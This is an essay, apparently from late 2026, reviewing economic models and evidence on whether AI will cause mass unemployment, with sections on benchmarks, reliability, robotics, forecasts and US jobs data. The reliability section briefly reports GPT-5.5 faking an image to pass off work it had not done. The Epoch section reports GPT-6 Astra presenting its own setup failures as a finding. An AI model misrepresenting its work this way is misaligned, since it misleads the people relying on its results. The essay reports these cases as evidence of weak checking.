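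The table uses their production function with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. One machine does an automated task as well as one worker, and a wage of 1 is what people would earn with no machines.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with 10 machines per worker | Wage with 100 machines per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.7 | 10.0 |
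| 90% | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Wages therefore depend on how fast capital accumulates relative to automation. When machines can do 90% of tasks, workers are hardly better off with ten machines per worker than with none, but 30 times better off with a hundred. Wages can also fall very suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's own examples, they grow rapidly until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before machines can do 91%.

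If there are always enough harder tasks, wages can rise forever. Korinek and Suh also consider a case where the finite capacity of the human brain limits how complex human tasks can be. Machines then eventually reach that limit, and wages collapse no matter how much people save.

Bottlenecks might also start to work against people. Today, a firm may refuse to automate nine tenths of a job if the machine's mistakes would ruin the whole product. Trammell points out that firms could later exclude people from the last tenth for the same reason, because people would then be the slow or unreliable part. Patel imagines production lines where AI systems think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in a form people can't read.

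### Institutions that change slowly

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but expect the pace of its effects to depend on how fast people and organisations change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor made the broader case a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

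Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests as models improve, so they don't treat this gap as permanent. They also don't want to preserve every institutional delay, and they ask how drug testing could become faster.

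Imas says that automatic switching took about 20 years to replace telephone operators, between 1920 and 1940, although the technology already existed. The operators found other work, but at lower pay. A slow transition to AI may therefore prevent mass unemployment without protecting the people who lose their jobs.

Cost can also delay automation. *Discussion* (Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian 2025), a reply to Restrepo by three economists, cites a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. The study estimated that employing people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Twenty years of halving would cut costs a millionfold, so a delay that long is plausible only for tasks that are still extremely expensive to automate.

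Their evidence about technical limits quickly became outdated. At the time, the best AI system scored 16% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, while the average person scored 62%. They suggested that closing such gaps might take many orders of magnitude more computing power, but AI systems have since scored far above 16%. The cost of using AI in workplaces is a separate question, but a low test score is a poor reason to expect decades of delay.

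### Disruption without mass unemployment

In *Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, Guy Berger (2026) is reasonably confident that AI will not cause persistent mass unemployment, meaning joblessness at least as high as in 2009–13 and lasting longer. He still expects a lot of disruption, much of it very unpleasant, with falling wages and expensive career changes for the workers affected. Berger claims expertise in labour markets but not in AI.

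The two predictions are compatible because total employment can stay steady while individuals lose their jobs. If five million jobs disappear in a year and five million others appear, the net change is zero, but millions of people have had to find new work. Berger also expects more change within occupations than between them, as people keep their job titles but need different skills.

Timing is central to his view. He expects a long series of transitions, some of them rapid, staggered over years and probably decades. If AI eventually eliminated 60% of today's jobs over 30 years, an average of 2% of today's jobs would disappear each year. If it took only five years, the average would be 12% a year, and new jobs would have to appear six times as fast to keep up.

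The weak point is the assumption that the transitions will be staggered. Patel argues that an AI system able to replace software engineers completely could probably replace accountants and analysts too. If he is right, many occupations could change at once, although differences in regulation and in how firms work would still spread out the job losses somewhat.

Berger also thinks that people who predict both explosive growth and mass unemployment have not explained what all the extra output would be for. This is a good objection to the idea that AI will make the economy shrink because unemployed people stop buying things. Imas similarly concludes that the economy would shrink in this way only if the owners of capital stopped both spending and investing. But they could keep investing in data centres, power stations and robots. Everything the economy produced could then have a use, even if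 few people had jobs.

Berger advises against trusting highly confident predictions about the labour market, including his own. He also expects recessions, not AI, to remain the main cause of changes in total unemployment.

### Comparative advantage

Even if machines become better than people at every job, both can still gain from trade because of comparative advantage. The party with the comparative advantage in a task is the one that gives up least by doing it, even if the other does it better.

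Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or make 10 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or make one repair. The AI is faster at both. But in the time each takes to make one repair, the AI could write 10 reports and the person only one. If the person takes over 10 repairs, the AI can write 100 more reports and the person writes 10 fewer, so the economy gains 90 reports.

A person's pay depends on what else an AI could do with its time, because that affects what the AI would charge for the same work. A customer won't pay a person more for a repair than the AI would charge.

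| | AI time is unlimited at $0.50 an hour | Computing power is scarce and each report sells for $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour of AI time | $0.50 | $1,000 |
| Cost of having the AI make one repair | $0.05 | $100 |
| Most the person can earn per hour from repairs | $0.05 | $100 |

The person has something to sell in both cases, but nobody can live on $0.05 an hour. Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but that gain may not cover food and rent. The guarantee also assumes that hiring people costs nothing beyond their wages. If supervising the person cost $0.10 an hour, the job in the first case would disappear.

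Whether human work keeps its value therefore depends on how scarce computing power and energy are. If there were so much computing power that reports sold for $0.10 each, an hour of AI time would be worth $10 and the person could earn at most $1. Scarce energy makes AI time more expensive, which lets people charge more for their work, but it also raises what they pay for heating and food.

Computing power is scarce now. Patel said in June 2026 that renting an H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. Before AI, computing power usually lost value over time. Trammell describes Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, as the value of computation halving every 18 months.

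Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives figures that suggest computing power has a lot of room to grow. The world's computers can perform about 10²¹ operations a second, equal to between 1,000 and 100,000 human brains, and the limit may be around 10⁵⁴. The comparison with brains is very rough, since a computer needs only one operation for a sum that may take a brain the equivalent of billions. Still, the scarcity of computing power that protects wages today might not last.

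Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses the common comparison of people living alongside AGI to ants living alongside people. One hopeful reply is that even a vastly superior system has limited time, so it could usefully trade with weaker creatures. Restrepo qualifies this. A large enough trading partner need not leave any essential kind of work to the other. It can produce everything itself, and its costs then set the price of the smaller partner's work, as they do for the repairs at $0.05.

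### The comparison with horses

Horses still had a comparative advantage in some kinds of work after engines came into use, since an hour of a lorry's time was worth far more than an hour of a horse's. But fewer and fewer horses could earn the cost of their feed and stabling, so their owners stopped breeding them for work. This is a strong argument against the view that comparative advantage protects a worker's livelihood.

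The comparison between human workers and horses holds less well in other respects. A horse could do only a few jobs and could not train for new ones. It also had no savings, no vote, and no money to spend on the services of other horses. People who own enough shares could live on their dividends even if their work were worth $0.05 an hour, so the comparison fits people without property much better than it fits people in general.

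Imas thinks the crucial difference is whether customers care who does the work. People used horses to move things, and engines moved them just as well. If a patient wants comfort from another human, replacing the nurse with a machine makes the service worse. Many of the horses that remain in rich countries belong to people who enjoy riding or racing, which gives this argument some support. But there are far fewer horses now than when the economy depended on them.

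### Wages when machines can do every job

Restrepo's finding that the cost of computing power would set wages assumes that computing power can do all useful work and that its supply grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, but may leave some supplementary work entirely to humans. The cost of computing power also caps pay in those jobs, since machines would take over any that paid more.

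Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high with AGI as without it. A group of workers could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive market, employers outside the zone must pay them at least as much as they could earn inside it.

This result sounds much more optimistic than Korinek and Suh's collapse in wages, but the two are compatible because Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power. In the earlier table, full automation likewise returns the wage to 1, its level without machines, so workers lose the premium they earned while machines still required human labor. Neil Thompson and his colleagues similarly object that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers.

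The argument for the no-AGI zone also fails if production needs land, energy or minerals, because the zone would have to outbid the rest of the economy for them. If natural resources were fixed in supply and always earned 5% of income, and machines did the work of a thousand times today's labour force, wages would fall to about 71% of their old level, all else equal. If resources earned 20% of income instead, wages would fall to about 25%. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which would reduce the loss.

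Several models from 2026 are more optimistic about the period before full automation. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) assumes that AI and human labour can replace each other only imperfectly. As in the earlier formula, labour's share falls if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, but the wage falls only if it is above 1/α, where α is physical capital's share of income. If α is one third, any elasticity between 1 and 3 gives workers higher pay but a smaller share of income. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) assumes competitive markets and constant returns to scale. Using data on twelve industrialised countries, it estimates that further automation would raise average wages but could lower them in some sectors.

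*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines what happens as the share of tasks that require people shrinks to zero. Its main example combines physical capital with a mixture of human and artificial labour. Once artificial labour dominates that mixture, human labour's share of income falls towards zero. Total pay is that share multiplied by output, so it falls only when the share shrinks faster than output grows.

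Society could also decide to keep some work for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If there were enough such jobs, wages could keep growing even after machines could do everything. Slowing automation could also benefit workers greatly, but the economy would give up a growing fraction of its potential output. A country that did this would fall further behind the others every year.

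## Which technical advances mass unemployment would require, and when they may come

Mass unemployment could begin long before full automation. US unemployment peaked at 10% after the 2008 financial crisis, and automating a small fraction of jobs would be enough to match that if the people who lost them could not find others. Finding another job would be much easier if the changes were staggered, as Berger expects, than if machines took over most office work within a few years.

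AI can also help with a job long before it can replace the person who does it. The table lists six things that replacement may require, though few jobs need all six (accounting requires little dexterity, for example).

| Requirement | Enough to help a worker | Needed to replace one |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | Completes the parts that the worker hands over | Gets from the first request to an accepted result |
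| Reliability | Is usually right, and the worker catches the mistakes | Makes so few uncaught mistakes that nobody has to check everything |
| Learning on the job | Follows instructions each time | Remembers corrections and gets better over months |
| Judgement | Suggests options | Decides what is worth doing and notices when a result looks wrong |
| Physical dexterity | Repeats one movement in a fixed place | Copes with all the objects and places the job involves |
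| Chips and power | Costs little for occasional use | Costs less than a wage all day, for millions of workers at once |

### Long tasks without help

The Remote Labor Index is the most direct test of whether AI agents can complete paid work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers on the platform Upwork had been paid to do, such as floor plans, animations, data analysis and web apps. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Three human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's, and the agent succeeds if at least two think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

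When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, at 15.8% by July 2026. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) cites Anthropic figures that put its successor, Fable 5.2, at 41.3% in November, against about 21% for both Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has doubled about every three months. That pace can't last much longer, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%, but even a much slower rise would soon cover most of the index.

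Part of the improvement came from how the models were set up. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. This is fair, because an employer could do the same.

Agents in the July tests did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some things a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but finished hours' worth of coding or digital art in minutes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task, in human working time, an AI system can complete. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates that this length has been doubling every three and a half months for coding tasks, the only kind it covers. Extrapolating from that trend to predict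 when AI will be able to do a year of any kind of work would be a mistake.

A score of 41.3% also doesn't mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers. The index leaves out physical labour, work that involves talking to the client, and projects whose success takes a long time to judge. In the projects it does include, someone has already worked out what the client wants and written it down. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests for the research group Epoch AI, and concluded that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession. On one of those tests, which covers multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting, the best model already scores 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. But no such test includes finding out what a client is worried about, which a bank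 needs its staff to be able to do.

### Reliability on every attempt

Most jobs consist of many steps, and a mistake in one can ruin the rest. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes 20 steps without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 95%, it does so about 36% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps without a mistake | 100 steps without a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
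| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. People also make many mistakes at work, but they usually notice and fix them. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time at each step and fixes nine out of ten of its errors. Then only 0.5% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and it completes a 20-step task about 90% of the time, more often than an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step but never checks its work.

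AI systems are still weak at checking work, however. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to agree with human evaluations of earlier models. The judge accepted 17.9% of the projects done by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators accepted 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. A judge can only catch this by inspecting the 3D model, which requires the same skills as the original job.

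*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently 18 AI models answer 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times without tools. The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The paper also estimated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86%.

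The best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on one try. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have been right on all 16 tries for only about 70% of the questions, but it was for 92.4%. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. This helps an employer, who can learn which cases to give to a person. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes, which are much harder to plan around.

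The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than AI models. People answered only one question per group, and individuals were right 90.8% of the time, after Kelly and colleagues had removed questions that more than one person in four got wrong. They had also chosen questions that some AI model had failed, which put the models at a disadvantage. No one was asked the same questions four times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%. The models were weakest at reading images. Misreading an image caused 73% of their wrong answers, and more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

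### Learning on the job

A new employee is often not much use in the first few weeks and becomes valuable by learning how the workplace runs. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed between releases, so an agent learns about a workplace mainly from notes, files and instructions it can consult. This is enough for an AI that assists a worker, because the worker supplies whatever it is missing. An AI that replaced the worker would have to use a correction from March to do better work in June, even if nobody had written the correction down as a rule.

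Researchers have measured this requirement less than any other. Each project in the Remote Labor Index stands alone, so an agent can pass one without having learned anything from the last. A test at Epoch AI offers a little evidence. Staff gave Fable 5.1 many examples of the organisation's graphic style and asked it for a chart. Its chart contained far too much information, while Epoch's own designer produced something clean and simple. The designer had presumably absorbed preferences that are hard to infer from the examples.

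Slow learning by individual AI agents might not protect workers for long. A developer who fixes a mistake in a model fixes it in every copy, whereas when one clerk learns from a mistake, other clerks may keep making it. Frequent new releases could therefore partly make up for how little agents learn between releases. They would help least with knowledge that only one employer has.

### Judgement on open-ended work

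The chart was part of a larger attempt by Epoch AI to automate its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models regular tasks from the organisation, including graphic design and research planning, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would normally have told a person who submitted any of this work to revise it or start again.

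The models were good at coding and data analysis and worse at deciding what to do. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the answers it was collecting that 22% of runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, when a competent researcher would have suspected the setup. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and again none met the standard.

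Epoch is a research organisation, so its results are weak evidence about jobs that require much less judgement, such as call-centre work. But they do suggest why employment could react late and then quickly. Whether a model's work meets 65% or 90% of the criteria, a person still has to find and fix the faults. Once the work meets all of them, the employer can hand the task over to the model. Hong and colleagues had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated it.

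### Physical dexterity

Robots have improved faster than some specialists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday manual tasks admits he "wildly underestimated" what simple robots could do. He had thought robots would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but cameras were enough, given more demonstrations. To provide these, a person guides the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times, and developers train a model on the recordings.

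In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. At one attempt a minute, a 4% failure rate would mean about 19 failures in an eight-hour shift. If a worker has to stand by to fix them, one robot saves no labour. The same worker could look after ten robots, with a failure every two and a half minutes, if each failure took only a few seconds to fix.

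General-purpose language models are less reliable when they control a robot's body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control the joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they direct a controller that already handles movement. *Robot-Use Agents* describes another problem, the delay between commands while a model thinks. This delay is harmless when a robot is folding towels but not when it is helping a patient out of bed.

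The Mercedes-Benz trial covers one kind of task in a place that engineers designed for it. A plumber works in a different kitchen every day, often with badly installed pipes. To replace plumbers, robots would have to succeed in places they have never been, without hundreds of demonstrations for each one.

### Chips and power at a low enough price

The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

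Employers often want the newest model, though, so they don't get all of that saving. The Center for AI Safety allowed most agents $50 per project but had to allow $150 for Fable 5, which cost more for each piece of text. If Fable 5 had used all $150 every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, since clients would have rejected more than five in six, while the average freelancer charged $633. With the same budget and Fable 5.2's success rate, each accepted project would cost about $363, plus the time somebody spends rejecting the failures. Better reliability can therefore make AI cheaper than a worker even if chips don't get any cheaper.

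The price of using an AI agent for steady office work is already low. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 for every million tokens (short pieces of text) the model reads and $40 for every million it writes. An agent that read a million tokens and wrote 100,000 in an hour would cost $12. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR now tries to measure the point at which an agent becomes more expensive than a person, which depends partly on how much effort the agent wastes on dead ends.

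Replacing millions of people at once would depend on the supply of chips and electricity. Suppose each office worker's replacement needed one chip running all the time, and each chip used a kilowatt including cooling. Ten million replacements would then need 10 gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The true figure could be much lower, since one chip can serve many agents, or higher if agents do more computation per task. Either way, a rush to replace workers would push up the price of computing power, which would keep people competitive for longer, as in the earlier example of reports and repairs.

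### Why office work and physical work may go at different times

Once a model can do an office job, its developer can run another copy within minutes if spare chips are available. Robots would spread more slowly, because each one has to be built in a factory and be physically present where it works. If factories made 100,000 capable humanoids in the first year and doubled production every year, they would have made about 3 million after five years and 100 million after ten. Training robots is also slower, because developers have had to record many of the demonstrations themselves, while language model developers started with an enormous amount of existing written work.

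Hinchcliffe therefore expects a shock to office work first and a wave of humanoid robots later. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. But Mollick stresses that this excludes dealing with the physical world and other people, and that using a computer is only one part of most jobs.

The length of the gap between automating office work and automating physical work could decide whether there is mass unemployment. If office work were automated in 2030 and physical work in 2045, people who lost office jobs could move into building, care and repairs, probably for less pay as more of them competed for the same jobs. Lower wages would also make robots less attractive to employers and lengthen the gap. But a 50-year-old accountant can't quickly become an electrician, and demand for electricians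 is limited. A gap of two or three years would hardly help, because few people would finish retraining before robots arrived.

### AI that speeds up AI research

All of these dates would be earlier if AI did more of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside investigation of whether that is happening. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

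The public evidence that the pace has doubled is inconclusive. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

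Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if progress really has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose computing power used to provide a third of the progress and better methods two thirds. If computing power still contributes the same amount, methods must contribute five thirds of the old total for progress to double, which is 2.5 times as much as before. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If their labour and the experiments matter equally, improving methods 2.5 times as fast takes about 6 times as much labour (2.5 squared).

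Cotra's range at this point is 4 to 9 times. She raises it to about 10 because each new improvement is harder to find than the last, and Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, since starting from 1.4 instead of 2 gives about 2.6 by the same steps, before adjusting for improvements becoming harder to find.

Suppose an AI system that could do most office work were six years away at the old pace of progress. At double that pace, it would be three years away. If the pace doubled again after a year, the first year would bring two years' worth of progress and the second would bring four, so the system would arrive in two years. Cotra takes very short timelines seriously because progress could compound in this way.

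Faster AI research would shorten some parts of the wait more than others. METR's estimate concerns well-defined tasks, which AI models already do best, but replacing people also requires judgement and learning. Faster research could produce better software for robots, but companies would still have to build the robots and the power stations to run everything. Measurement may also lag behind, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

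### Forecasts and their record

Forecasts of full automation range from a few years away to the next century, and some of the spread comes from the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, reports a combined forecast of an even chance that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For every occupation, the forecast gives the same chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that even specialists have no firm idea of the answer.

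Shorter forecasts mostly extend recent trends. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates Anthropic's internal figures and projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation of that research is plausible by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the present acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year. Neither writer is predicting job losses, and a company could automate its AI research years before anyone automated hospitals. Epoch's Anson Ho tried to automate his own research job and AI failed every task, but he expected that to change by the end of the decade.

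Past forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) and the general public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

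This is a good reason to expect earlier dates than the survey's, perhaps much earlier. It is weaker evidence about unemployment, because these questions were about benchmarks and sales. A hundred billion dollars is about 0.6% of what Americans earn from work in a year, so AI companies could grow much faster than expected and still be small compared with the labour market. Some of the requirements also depend on things that benchmark forecasts don't cover, such as how quickly factories can build robots.

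The best-known forecast of large job losses from a company leader came in May 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The upper figure would be twice the peak that followed the 2008 crisis. He was talking about office work, where the technical requirements are closest to being met. The five-year period ends in May 2030.

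## What employment figures show so far

Eighteen months after Amodei's forecast, US unemployment is well below the 10% to 20% he warned of. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces Bureau of Labor Statistics figures, gives a rate of 4.0% for November 2026, or 6.9 million people. A rate of 10% would mean about 17 million unemployed people.

Unemployment could be one of the last figures to change. If AI were replacing workers, employment should first fall in the jobs that AI can do, relative to other jobs. Pay should weaken even as output keeps growing, and labour's share of income should drop. Each of these can have other causes, so all three together would be much better evidence than any one of them, especially in the occupations that use AI most. In an ordinary recession, for instance, employment and pay growth fall, but output falls too. Pay may also fall late, since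 in Korinek and Suh's model wages can rise until machines can do most tasks.

### Unemployment and layoffs

Firms are adding very few jobs. US employers cut a net 6,000 in November, when economists had expected a gain of about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Revisions took another 78,000 off the figures for September and October. Unemployment fell anyway, partly because the labour force shrank by 178,000, and people who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker says that job growth averaged 47,000 a month over three months. Most estimates suggest that this is enough to keep unemployment from rising, because there is almost no net immigration. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) connects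 employers' caution with high interest rates and inflation.

Layoffs have stayed very low. The journalist Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, 1% of all employees. In early November, new claims for unemployment benefit averaged 195,000 a week over four weeks, the lowest level in the history of the series according to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Goldman's economists note that the wave of AI layoffs feared at the start of 2026 did not come. They expect another year of few hires and few layoffs before AI has a larger effect.

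Some AI layoffs could be hidden in these totals. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, about 3% of whom said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. Three times as many reported a promotion or advancement they believed was related to AI. If 3% of the whole labour force had lost jobs to AI, that would be about 5 million people, or roughly 120,000 a month, which is easy to miss among 1.6 million monthly layoffs. But only about 40 people in the survey reported losing a job to AI, and some of them may be wrong about the cause.

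The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked for a more general effect in an analysis of 14 October and found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The mix of occupations had not clearly shifted with AI's arrival either. The lab's work draws on the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, according to *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), a Stanford research summary. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that this survey's sample is too small for detailed comparisons within narrow age groups. Yale's result is therefore good evidence against a large effect across the economy, but weak evidence against one confined to a small group.

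### McCrory and Amodei

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, has also found no significant effect on the US labour market. In March, *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) introduced a measure called observed exposure, which combines what language models could do in theory with what people use them for. In July, McCrory compared workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment had not risen more in the exposed group. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the next year.

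*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei, whose position has moved back and forth. In January 2026, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could create a lasting underclass of people with no work or very low pay. In May, he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would spend all their time on the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June, he again warned that lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology.

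McCrory's forecast covers the year to July 2027 and Amodei's covers the five years to May 2030, so the two are compatible. The two men disagree more about the present. If AI were already a general substitute for labour, unemployment should have risen faster among workers exposed to AI than among others.

However, McCrory's comparison could miss people looking for their first job. The government's survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never had one aren't counted under any occupation. If firms respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, unemployment among exposed workers could still look normal.

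### Jobs that firms never filled

A firm can shrink without dismissing anyone if it doesn't replace people who leave. Employers made 5.4 million hires in September. If they had made 3% fewer and nothing else had changed, there would have been 162,000 fewer jobs. A 10% rise in layoffs would have caused the same loss, but the layoff figures would not show a drop in hiring.

In *1m+ missing jobs*, written for Axios, Irwin and Brown (2026) report that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, an estimated 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. Their researchers say that most of the missing workers were never hired.

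The 1.5 million figure depends heavily on the assumed trend. Lowering the trend's annual growth rate after 2019 by half a percentage point, to account for an ageing population for example, would remove about three quarters of the gap. The actual decline is harder to dismiss. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

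The timing suggests that AI did not cause all of this. In April 2023, firms were still reversing a pandemic hiring boom and interest rates had risen sharply, both of which the researchers name as possible causes. Even in late 2025, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, so not many firms could have replaced whole office jobs with AI before then. But they may have needed fewer people because AI made the remaining staff faster.

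The report's figures on job advertisements are more direct evidence of an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, the share hardly changed.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on beginners. The three Stanford researchers used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or do, then divided them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

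Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. This shortfall had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

This is consistent with Yale's result. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those workers removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample. Employment grew by about 6% across the firms and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

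The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the rate fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in others. Job losses were largest in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to help with their own work. This is what one would expect if AI were replacing beginners, since firms that just couldn't afford to borrow would have no reason to cut those jobs in particular.

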